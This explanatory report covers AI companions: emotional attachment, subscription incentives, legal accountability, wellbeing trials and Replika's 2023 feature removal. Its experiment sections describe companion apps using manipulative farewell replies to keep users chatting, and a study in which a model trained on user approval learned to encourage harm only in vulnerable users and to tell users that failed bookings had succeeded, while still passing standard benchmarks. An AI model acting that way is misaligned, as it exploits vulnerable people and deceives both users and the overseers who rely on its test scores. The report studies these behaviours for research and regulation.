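# AI companions: who answers for harm, and what companies must disclose, when emotional attachment conflicts with business aims and safety rules

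## What AI companions are and why their makers' aims conflict

An AI companion is a chatbot with which a person has an ongoing emotional relationship. The person may treat it as a friend, a romantic partner or a character in a long shared story, and may talk to it every day for years. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose, while others built a general assistant and found that some users had grown attached to it. In both cases, the company that makes the chatbot available, called the operator, sets limits on its replies and can alter it or switch it off. The operator also has a business to run and a growing set of legal duties to protect users from harm. Since 2023, these interests have conflicted in product decisions, wrongful-death suits and the first statutes on AI companions.

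Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "AI companion". *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) limits the term to systems "designed for sustained social and emotional interaction". Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, include any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. The broader definition fits the disputes better, since some of the most bitter involve ChatGPT, a general assistant. Legislators have also written their own definitions, such as that of "companion chatbot" in California's SB 243.

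Emotional attachment is a felt bond that the user seeks to maintain and would be distressed to lose. It is not harmful in itself, but it becomes emotional dependence when it is strong enough to damage the user's wellbeing, other relationships or ability to stop using the chatbot. *From Reliance to Overreliance* separates how a person relies on a chatbot from the effects of that reliance, so heavy reliance alone does not prove harm. Dependence is also hard to detect, because a single comforting reply may be appropriate and a filter that checks replies one at a time will miss a pattern that takes months to form.

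### Three kinds of companion

Replika and Kindroid are apps made almost entirely for companionship. The user shapes one partner's personality and builds a shared history with it. On Character.AI, users write characters, often borrowed from fiction, that other users can chat with. ChatGPT is a general assistant that most people use to look something up or finish a task, though a minority treat it as a companion.

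Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, draw a similar distinction and think it affects how relationships break. An operator that sells the bond has a commercial reason to preserve it, even under outside pressure over content. Where companionship is a side effect, a decision about infrastructure or strategy can end the bond without anyone at the company having considered it.

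Estimates of how many people have such relationships depend heavily on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults. One in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, but only 4% said they used them for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) gives a figure of 27% of adult internet users, using a much broader definition of emotional or social involvement.

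Roughly one American teenager in eight uses a chatbot for emotional support, and many more have tried an AI companion. Pew found that 12% of American teenagers used chatbots for emotional support and 16% for casual conversation, according to Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*. The charity Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers in spring 2025 and also found a figure of 12% for emotional or mental health support, though 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily.

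User counts for the services themselves are rougher. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million for the app Chai and 2.5 million for Replika. It also lists over 660 million for the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, apparently counting everyone who has used it. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint against Character.AI (2026) gives the platform over 20 million monthly users. A Chinese market survey, 财讯网's *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), gives ChatGPT about a billion. If one in a hundred ChatGPT users treated it as a companion, that would be ten million people, four times Replika's user base. General assistants may well host more companion relationships than the apps designed for them.

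### How each kind earns money

Companion apps make most of their money from subscriptions. Replika and Kindroid charge for higher tiers with features such as better memory, unlimited messages and sexual content. Eom and colleagues argue that such companies are really selling continuity, because access to the relationship depends on ongoing payment. The business therefore depends almost entirely on retention, the share of users still using or paying after a given time. A user who feels less lonely and cancels may have had the best possible result from the product, but the company loses the subscription income.

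Character.AI makes money from subscriptions and advertising. In 2025 it earned most of its revenue from a $9.99 monthly plan with extras such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Paying users also get better memory, faster replies, newer models and ad-free chats. Advertising gives an operator a reason to care about engagement (how much people use the product), because more time in the app leaves room for more ads.

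But every reply also uses computing power, which the company must pay for. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts Character.AI's computing bill at $56.1 million for January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month, against monthly revenue of a little more than $5.3 million. A free user who talks for hours can therefore lose the company money. The most valuable customer is attached enough to keep paying but chats relatively little, which complicates the familiar charge that companion companies simply maximise screen time. The market has still grown quickly. PYMNTS reports $150 million in mobile revenue for companion apps in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure for the same quarter of 2023.

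财讯网 reports that ChatGPT's app brings in more than $200 million a month, and ChatGPT now also carries advertising. Shopping and software brands account for nearly half of the advertisements, according to Founder Park's *谁在 ChatGPT 上投广告？* (2026). None of this income requires an emotional bond, but a user who feels one is presumably slower to move to a competitor, so OpenAI benefits from attachment even though it didn't set out to sell it.

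Eom and colleagues point out that companies can also feed intimate conversations back into their models, which then become better at drawing out more of them. Knox and colleagues list commercial incentives and the optimisation of engagement metrics among the likely causes of harmful traits in companions, and cite XiaoIce as a system whose developers explicitly optimised for engagement. They offer these causal links as hypotheses to be tested. If they are right, a company can create a manipulative product without any employee asking for one, simply by keeping whichever version held users longest.

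### Why people become attached

De Freitas, a researcher at Harvard Business School, uses attachment theory to explain the bond people form with AI companions. Psychologists developed the theory to describe infants and their caregivers, then extended it to adults. According to the theory, people in distress seek out someone they see as reliable or protective. An attachment relationship has four markers: people try to stay close to the other party, suffer when separated from it, turn to it for comfort, and get a sense of security from it that helps them pursue other things.

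De Freitas finds all four markers among users of AI companions. In an interview study of 14 Replika users, people talked to the app daily, some before bed or over lunch, and some kept it open while they worked. Users have also grieved after updates and reported relief from loneliness. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for the last marker is the weakest. A few studies suggest that companions help people in the rest of their lives, but these studies rarely compare that help with other kinds of support.

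Several features make the attachment strong. A companion responds to what the user has just told it, which a celebrity on a screen cannot do. It is available at any hour, validates the user's feelings and seems not to judge. De Freitas compares companions with objects, celebrities, pets and human beings on seven such features, and only companions have all of them. In this comparison, friends and partners are not always available and can be judgemental. The comparison uses De Freitas's own classification of ideal types, so it suggests where to look for strong attachment but does not measure it.

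The most original part of the account concerns a different system, caregiving. People seek comfort when they are distressed, and they feel an urge to give it when someone else appears to be. A chatbot can trigger the urge to give comfort by producing messages that read as loneliness, hurt or fear. Leaving then means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning something that seems to need help. De Freitas calls this caregiving-system capture.

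Interviews show that some users feel this pull, but not how common it is. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), participants described companions that expressed needs of their own; one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it that she loved it. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who put off their next conversation because they worried about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to it.

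The theory makes two testable predictions. First, a chatbot's simulated distress should keep users talking longer when they are already strongly attached to it. Second, guilt or a sense of responsibility towards the chatbot should help explain why some users withdraw from other people, even after researchers account for how much comfort the chatbot gives those users.

For design and regulation, De Freitas would keep steady availability, validation and empathic replies, because they support a secure attachment, but would remove simulated distress when the user tries to leave. The case for removing simulated distress is clearer than the case for keeping the other features, because validation can become sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interest. A companion that never disagrees may harm users even if it never asks them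 to stay.

### The two directions of the conflict

Attachment can keep people using an AI companion even when doing so is unsafe. For example, a man might say good night to his companion at eleven because he has work in the morning. The companion replies that he always leaves first and that the nights are long, then asks him to stay ten more minutes. He stays for an hour because he worries about the program's feelings. He loses sleep, and the company gains a more committed subscriber.

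Safety measures can also break an attachment. A widow might talk for a year with a companion that uses her late husband's turns of phrase. Then one night, without warning her, the operator installs a stricter guardrail, a rule or filter that changes or stops replies for safety reasons. When she mentions missing him the next morning, she gets a helpline number and a paragraph about professional support. She may feel identity discontinuity, the sense that after an update the companion is no longer the same being.

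The harder an operator has worked to deepen users' attachment, the more distress it causes when it eventually makes a safety change. De Freitas advises companies to remove exploitative features and also to avoid abrupt updates, but a company that discovers a dangerous feature may have to choose between removing it quickly and phasing it out. An abrupt change may not weaken the attachment either, because attachment theory predicts that unreliable support makes some people more anxious and more insistent in seeking reassurance.

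Users cannot always tell whether a companion changed to cut costs or to improve safety. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes how Character.AI replaced models that users liked while adding content filters, age checks and many advertisements. One user called the new model "lobotomized". The article attributes the changes to both poor economics and tighter regulation.

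### Who answers, and who is told

Accountability means that someone must explain what happened, repair it or pay for it, while transparency means that someone must be given information. A company can provide one without the other. It might publish how often its chatbot referred users to a suicide helpline but owe those users nothing, or it might pay a bereaved family under a settlement that keeps the facts from the public. Who receives the information also matters, because a warning on a user's screen gives regulators no data, and users may never see what a company reports to a regulator.

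Warning users about a risk may do less than legislators hope. Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 long-term users and found that those who recognised the dangers generally carried on, setting rules for themselves and resigning themselves to the privacy risks. The researchers recruited from Reddit communities devoted to AI companionship, which probably include few people who quit in disgust. Even so, the finding is evidence against relying on warnings alone.

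Several parties might have to answer for harm. The model developer trained the underlying system. The operator chose to offer it as a product, and is often the same company, but may build on another firm's model. On a platform like Character.AI, the user who wrote a character also shaped how it behaves. An investor or licensee may have profited from the technology. Google, for example, struck a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI. The Information's *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning* reports that employees had worried before the deal about the effect of Character.AI's products on children. An app store distributes the app and may display an age rating. Finally, responsibility may fall on the user, who Eom and colleagues think ends up carrying most of the burden despite having the least control.

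The operator is the obvious party to answer for harm, but it may not stay in business. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) said the platform would close if no workable bid appeared. By December it had a buyer, subject to court approval, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) said adults' accounts and chat histories would pass to the new owner.

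Three of the four main legal routes to redress are older than AI companions, so lawyers have to fit an emotional bond into categories meant for faulty goods, misleading sales claims and misused records.

- Under product liability and negligence law, an injured user or a bereaved family sues for damages, arguing that the chatbot was defective or that the company took too little care.
- Consumer protection law allows public authorities, and in some places customers, to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as presenting an unsafe product as safe.
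- Data protection law limits how a company may collect and use personal information, and a regulator can fine a company that breaks it.
- Dedicated statutes set duties for companions specifically, such as a crisis protocol for detecting talk of suicide and referring the user to help, and some add a private right of action, which lets injured people sue without waiting for a public authority.

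## Experiments on what keeps users talking and how it affects them

Anyone who sues over or investigates a chatbot's design has to connect it to what users did and how they fared. Companies and academics have run experiments on both links. In some, they changed a chatbot's replies and measured how long people stayed. In others, they gave people a chatbot for a few weeks, or took one away, and measured loneliness and wellbeing.

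### Chai's engagement experiment

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is the frankest account from inside the industry. It describes how Chai Research tuned its chatbot for engagement and tested the result on its own customers. The company runs Chai, an app where users talk to characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. The chatbot was GPT-J, which the team had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it dull. GPT-J is long obsolete, but the method would work with any model.

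The team first used people's behavior in the chat to learn which replies they found engaging, because paying people to label replies would have been slow and expensive. A reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send more messages, and as a failure if the user pressed the button for a different reply. Chai also asked for star ratings on 5% of replies.

The team trained a reward model on 50 million partial conversations. This second, much smaller model estimates the probability that a reply is engaging, given the conversation so far. For each user message, the chatbot produced four candidate replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score. The chatbot itself did not change. Choosing among sixteen candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by roughly another 14%, but each extra candidate requires more computing power. One added second of delay shortened conversations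 by 3%.

For the live test, Chai randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without the reward model. Initial trials lasted about twelve hours and measured the average number of messages users sent per conversation. Chai then tested the most promising versions on new users for thirty days, with at least 10,000 people in each group.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
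|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 users in 100 would have remained after a month, a 30% improvement means that 13 do. The paper's summary also gives a gain in conversation length of "up to 70%", but the largest gain in its detailed results is about 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot.

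In this experiment, avoiding replies that users disliked did more to bring them back than prolonging the conversation did. That sounds like ordinary product improvement, so the result does not show that a company must manipulate people to keep them. But the team measured conversation length, retries, ratings and retention, which could not distinguish a user who was enjoying a story from one who couldn't get to sleep without the app. Chai's stated aim in the paper was to prioritise engagement in order to improve retention.

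### What a retained subscriber is worth

If a subscriber pays m dollars a month and stays each month with probability r, the company receives the first payment for certain, the second with probability r, the third with probability r², and so on. Its expected revenue from that subscriber is m + mr + mr² + … = m/(1−r). At $10 a month, raising r from 0.80 to 0.85 increases expected revenue by a third, from $50 to about $67. The effect grows as r approaches 1. Raising r from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles expected revenue from $100 to $200.

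If the computing needed to serve a subscriber costs c a month, the company's margin is (m−c)/(1−r). With c at $4, raising r from 0.80 to 0.85 increases the margin from $30 to $40. If subscribers stay only because they chat more, and that raises c to $5.50, the margin falls back to $30. A subscription business should therefore prefer Chai's combined reward, which produced the most retention with less extra conversation. Real subscribers don't leave at a constant rate, so the formula gives only a rough estimate of the incentive.

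### Messages that delay a goodbye

The moment when a user tries to leave is an obvious place to look for manipulation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. About 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion, contained a farewell. The share was more than half in the longest conversations. Software can therefore often detect when a user is about to leave.

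The researchers then audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times per app, for a total of 1,200 farewells. Only the apps' replies were real, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". Two coders judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

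PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative 59% of the time, Talkie's 57%, Replika's 31%, Character.AI's 26.5% and Chai's 13.5%. None of the replies from Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation, were manipulative. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish; the average across all six apps is 31%.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a purpose-built companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative messages modelled on those in the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

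| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
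| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes physically holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Every tactic tested kept people longer than a plain goodbye. The most effective was a hook, in which Jessie said there was "one more thing" to tell the user. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to fourteen times, appears to be based on message counts, and the comparison group sent almost no messages. The hook kept people on the app for about 80 extra seconds.

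Curiosity explained the effect of the hook, and anger explained much of the extra writing that the other messages provoked. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. Three-quarters of those people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, with some reassuring the chatbot.

Guilt explained none of the effect, and Jessie's plea of need was among the least effective messages. Both findings fit poorly with De Freitas's later theory that simulated distress keeps users engaged by triggering their urge to give care. But the theory concerns people who are already attached, and the participants had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes. Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It did not try the plea of need on long-standing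 users, which would test the theory more directly.

The crude tactics turned readers against the company. When the companion described grabbing the user's arm, readers' intention to quit rose from 46 to 74 and their rating of the company's liability from 58 to 76. They were also more inclined to say that it deserved to be sued (37 against 17). The hook produced no significant increase on any of these measures. If De Freitas and colleagues are right, complaints and lost customers will push companies away from clingy tactics but not from the hook, which is the most effective tactic. A law against manipulative retention that depended on user complaints would also miss the hook. However, the ratings come from people who read a single exchange, and someone who meets the same trick every night might tire of it.

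The audit cannot show who or what caused the apps to reply this way. A company might have written the instruction, or a reward model like Chai's might have scored such replies highly. Training on fiction might also produce them. So might personas written by users, since the researchers tested popular characters on Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie. Chai, which had published its method of training for engagement, had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics. Proving intent would require internal records such as system instructions, training objectives and test results. Flourish used none of these tactics, which suggests that a company can avoid them.

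### Training a chatbot on users' approval

Chai used its reward model only to choose among replies. A company can also train the chatbot itself on users' reactions, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the possible effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small Llama model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model chatted with simulated users, another model predicted whether those users would approve, and training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

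Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds when all the simulated users rewarded it. In therapy-like conversations, the model encouraged drug use and violence. As a booking assistant, it told users that failed bookings had gone through, because users could not see the errors and disliked hearing about them.

Most real users don't approve of harmful encouragement, so the researchers tried a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% did. The background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged harm in conversations with the 2% and gave everyone else suitable advice. If 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and two only of encouragement, a model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, while one that adapts to each user gets 100. Training for approval can therefore teach a model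 to single out vulnerable people without anyone instructing it to.

Such a model is hard to detect. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity matched the original model's. Adding safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings and backfired in others. The booking assistant, for example, stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of booking at all.

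Williams and colleagues found that a judge model could recognise the more blatant cases in conversations like those used in training. Only the company doing the training can run that check. A disclosure rule that asks for average benchmark scores would not reveal this kind of harm, so a regulator would need access to the conversations themselves or to the company's analysis of them.

No real people took part, and the researchers concede that some of the settings are unrealistic. However, the targeting persisted when they removed the explicit hint that users were gullible, and larger models also learned harmful behaviour. Their argument depends on only a small minority of real users rewarding bad replies.

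OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Given the choice, 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

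Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 American adults either discussed personal matters with one of these chatbots every other day or used no chatbot. Those who used the affirming version ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral version, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Users of the affirming version came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them, and this seems to have lowered their opinion of those people, though they did not spend less time with others.

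Ibrahim and colleagues did not train a model on participants' approval, so their work does not reproduce the targeting of vulnerable users. People can also like a reply without acting on it. In an experiment cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when its reasons were poor.

### What trials show about loneliness and wellbeing

Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would be without it or with a more responsibly designed one. Wellbeing trials differ in which of these comparisons they make, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

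The best evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness comes from experiments by De Freitas and three colleagues. Talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger, mainly because people felt heard. In a week-long study with daily 15-minute chats, the relief recurred but did not build up from one session to the next.

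The advantage is harder to find over longer periods. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, each student texted a random fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The two sets of results are compatible if the benefit of a chatbot lasts for an hour and that of a new acquaintance lasts longer.

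*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. It found no significant overall difference in loneliness or social health, though a trial of that size could easily miss a small effect in either direction. A month after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, which should temper claims that companions are addictive for everyone. The most favourable longer result, which De Freitas also reports, comes from a companion designed for wellness. Over six weeks, college students who had the app improved in wellbeing compared with students who did not.

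A second group of trials compares one chatbot with another, which gives more evidence about the effects of design. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one together, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, each combining text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation.

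On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could account for both changes. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day, however, finished the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so heavy use may have caused loneliness, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot.

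Differences between the groups were small and changed with the amount of use. For the same amount of use, voice users were a little less lonely and less dependent than text users. But the voice versions also led people to talk for longer (about six minutes a day with the expressive voice, against a little over four with text), and a comparison at equal use leaves out any effect of those extra minutes. Average dependence was low throughout, and 71.5% of participants had never used a companion app, so the trial is weak evidence about people who already have a relationship with one.

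Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a pattern in a Llama model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behavior, such as simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern at different strengths to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They then assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for four weeks of short conversations every weekday.

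At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The warm versions also increased attachment. They raised sadness at parting by 6 points on average, and that sadness, unlike the engagement gap, grew over the month. They raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by almost 6 points. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04).

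About 23% of participants grew more distressed at parting while liking the chatbot less, a pattern Kirk and colleagues describe as wanting without liking. They estimate that one extra person shows it for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations are also emotional. The pattern is a statistical profile over one month and falls well short of a diagnosis of dependence.

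Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, and the most extreme version put people off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth that attracted people most. The trial also exposes a flaw in training on quick ratings. Companies usually collect users' preferences after a single exchange, when a warm chatbot's advantage is greatest, so they will overestimate how much people keep liking it.

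The third approach is to take the chatbot away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, with a browser extension blocking the services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the period ended. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Some participants said they asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from ChatGPT. General mood and wellbeing did not measurably change.

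Most of these people used ChatGPT for work and other practical tasks, so the trial provides little evidence about companionship. It does suggest that a chatbot can displace human contact even when users are not attached to it. The results call for caution because only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey, against 86% of the two-week group, and about a fifth of the two-week group's completers broke the rules. Participants also knew what they had given up, which may have affected their answers. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people willing to abstain for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users.

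No randomised trial described here lasted longer than six weeks, but many companion relationships last for years. Longer studies have to observe people who chose to use a companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing through reduced contact with other people. Causation could run both ways, since someone whose friendships are fading has more reason to keep talking to a chatbot. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, describes dependence and displacement as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured as causal effects across the population.

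Trials are poorly suited to detecting rare, severe harm. Suppose prolonged use set off a suicidal crisis in one user in 10,000. A trial the size of Kirk and colleagues' would have about an 80% chance of including no cases, and its researchers were monitoring participants' welfare throughout. On a platform with 20 million users, the same rate would mean 2,000 people. A trial could therefore find an average effect of zero even if many users were severely harmed. Evidence of such harm has to come from users' chat logs and the companies' own records.

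## Replika: a removed feature, grieving users and a privacy fine

Trials lasting a few weeks cannot show how people react when a companion they have known for years suddenly changes. In February 2023 Luka, the San Francisco company that runs Replika, removed the app's erotic role-play without warning, just as an Italian regulator was acting to protect children. Many users grieved. Luka later received a €5 million fine for breaching privacy law, not for how it had treated those users.

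### What Luka sold

Luka marketed Replika as "the AI companion who cares". Chatting was free, and a subscription cost $19.99 a month, about $70 a year or $300 for life. Subscribers could make the companion their partner or spouse, talk to it by voice and engage in erotic role-play, which included flirting and sexual messages. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly half of users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Lincoln Daily News reported in *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* that paid features brought in around $2 million a month.

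Some users' attachment went well beyond the sexual feature. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises an analysis of 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021. Users in those posts felt that Replika had needs they must attend to, and some told it secrets they had told no human. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 users from Replika forums, who on average felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member.

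### The Italian order

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of Replika users in Italy. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) gives the grounds. Journalists who tested the app had found that it gave children wholly unsuitable replies. The authority then established that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and let them carry on chatting even if they said they were minors. The app stores rated Replika for people over 17, but its terms admitted teenagers from 13 with a parent's permission.

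A privacy regulator could act on this because European law requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Luka could not rely on a contract with its youngest users, since minors in Italy cannot make this kind of contract. Its privacy policy also did not explain how it used children's data. The Garante considered emotional harm from the start, adding that features meant to influence a person's mood could increase the risk to vulnerable people.

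The order took effect as soon as Luka received it, and the company had 20 days to report what it was doing to comply. The order applied only to Italy and did not mention erotic role-play. Luka complied by blocking the app there.

### The removal and the partial return

Luka also removed erotic role-play everywhere else. De Freitas and colleagues describe this as a response to the order, and Luka's later letters to the Garante list limits on sexual content among its safety measures. But Luka chose to make the removal worldwide, which the order did not require.

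When users began a sexual scene, the companion now replied "let's change the subject". Users did not know why it had changed or whether the change was permanent. They called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized", according to *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide helplines. People on the free version also complained of altered personalities, although they had never had access to the feature.

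Some of the anger was about money. The blogger giovanh (2023), in *Replika your money or your wife*, pointed out that people had bought a year's subscription in January and lost its main attraction in February. Luka gave no automatic refunds, so each customer had to dispute the purchase with Apple.

On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February go back to their original companion, including erotic role-play. A week later, in a letter asking the Garante to lift its order, the company presented the same arrangement as a restriction that limited sexual conversations to users already active on 1 February.

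That cut-off date rewarded existing customers but did not establish their age, since they had signed up when Replika, according to the Garante, had no age check. Luka argued that its paywall kept adult content out of children's reach, but a payment card is only weak evidence of adulthood.

Italian users lost the most, as adults there spent more than five months without their companions. The Garante suspended its order in June on condition that Luka improve its age checks and privacy information, but in mid-July the company still described the reopening as a future event. Luka had also promised that the Italian service would return with romance but no sexual conversation.

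### Evidence of grief

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts made by 3,784 people in Replika's Reddit communities in January and February 2023. They used software to classify the tone and emotion of each post, and searched for words related to mental health and refunds.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
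| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts increased sixfold while total posts increased fourfold, so the negative share rose from about 25% to 38%. The researchers found no such rise over the same weeks of 2022, or around another Replika update in June 2023. The removal therefore explains the rise much better than the season or a general dislike of updates.

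Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled sad. Sixty attributed the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing it. In a similar check of 100 posts that keywords had flagged for serious mental health problems, only 34 explicitly described such a problem, so the keyword counts need careful interpretation. Nearly all of those 34 attributed the problem to the changes.

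*Alignment Is Not Enough* presents the fivefold increase in mental health posts as part of the first causal evidence of harm, but De Freitas and colleagues concede that this part of their work cannot establish causation. Distressed people may have been more likely to post, and no one measured the same users' mental health before and after the feature was removed. The negative mood lasted "nearly a month", but the data end on 28 February, so it may have lasted longer. The data also cannot show whether the feature's return in March helped.

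Another survey helps distinguish grief from a customer's annoyance. Researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things they cared about. Expected mourning averaged 64 out of 100 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing Replika, but to mourn Replika more. Replika's chief executive helped publicise the survey in the company's official channels, which probably attracted the app's keenest users.

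### Experiments on imagined updates

De Freitas and colleagues think the mourning comes from identity discontinuity. To test this, they asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. One group imagined that nothing changed, while the other imagined that the companion became cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original companion.

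A second experiment, with 302 users, tested improvements. Some imagined a companion that understood language better, while others imagined one that could talk with more than 8,000 people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them.

| Imagined update | Average mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| No change | 8 |
| No change, with the option to go back | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 |
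| Companion turns cold, with the option to go back | 39 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| No change | 14 |
| Companion understands language better | 21 |
| Companion also loves hundreds of other users | 40 |

In both experiments, the sense that the companion was no longer the same statistically explained much of the effect on mourning. It also explained lower opinions of the product, so an operator that breaks the bond damages its own business too. Even a technical improvement raised mourning a little, which suggests that operators cannot safely assume users will welcome a better model. Users later reacted similarly to changes in ChatGPT.

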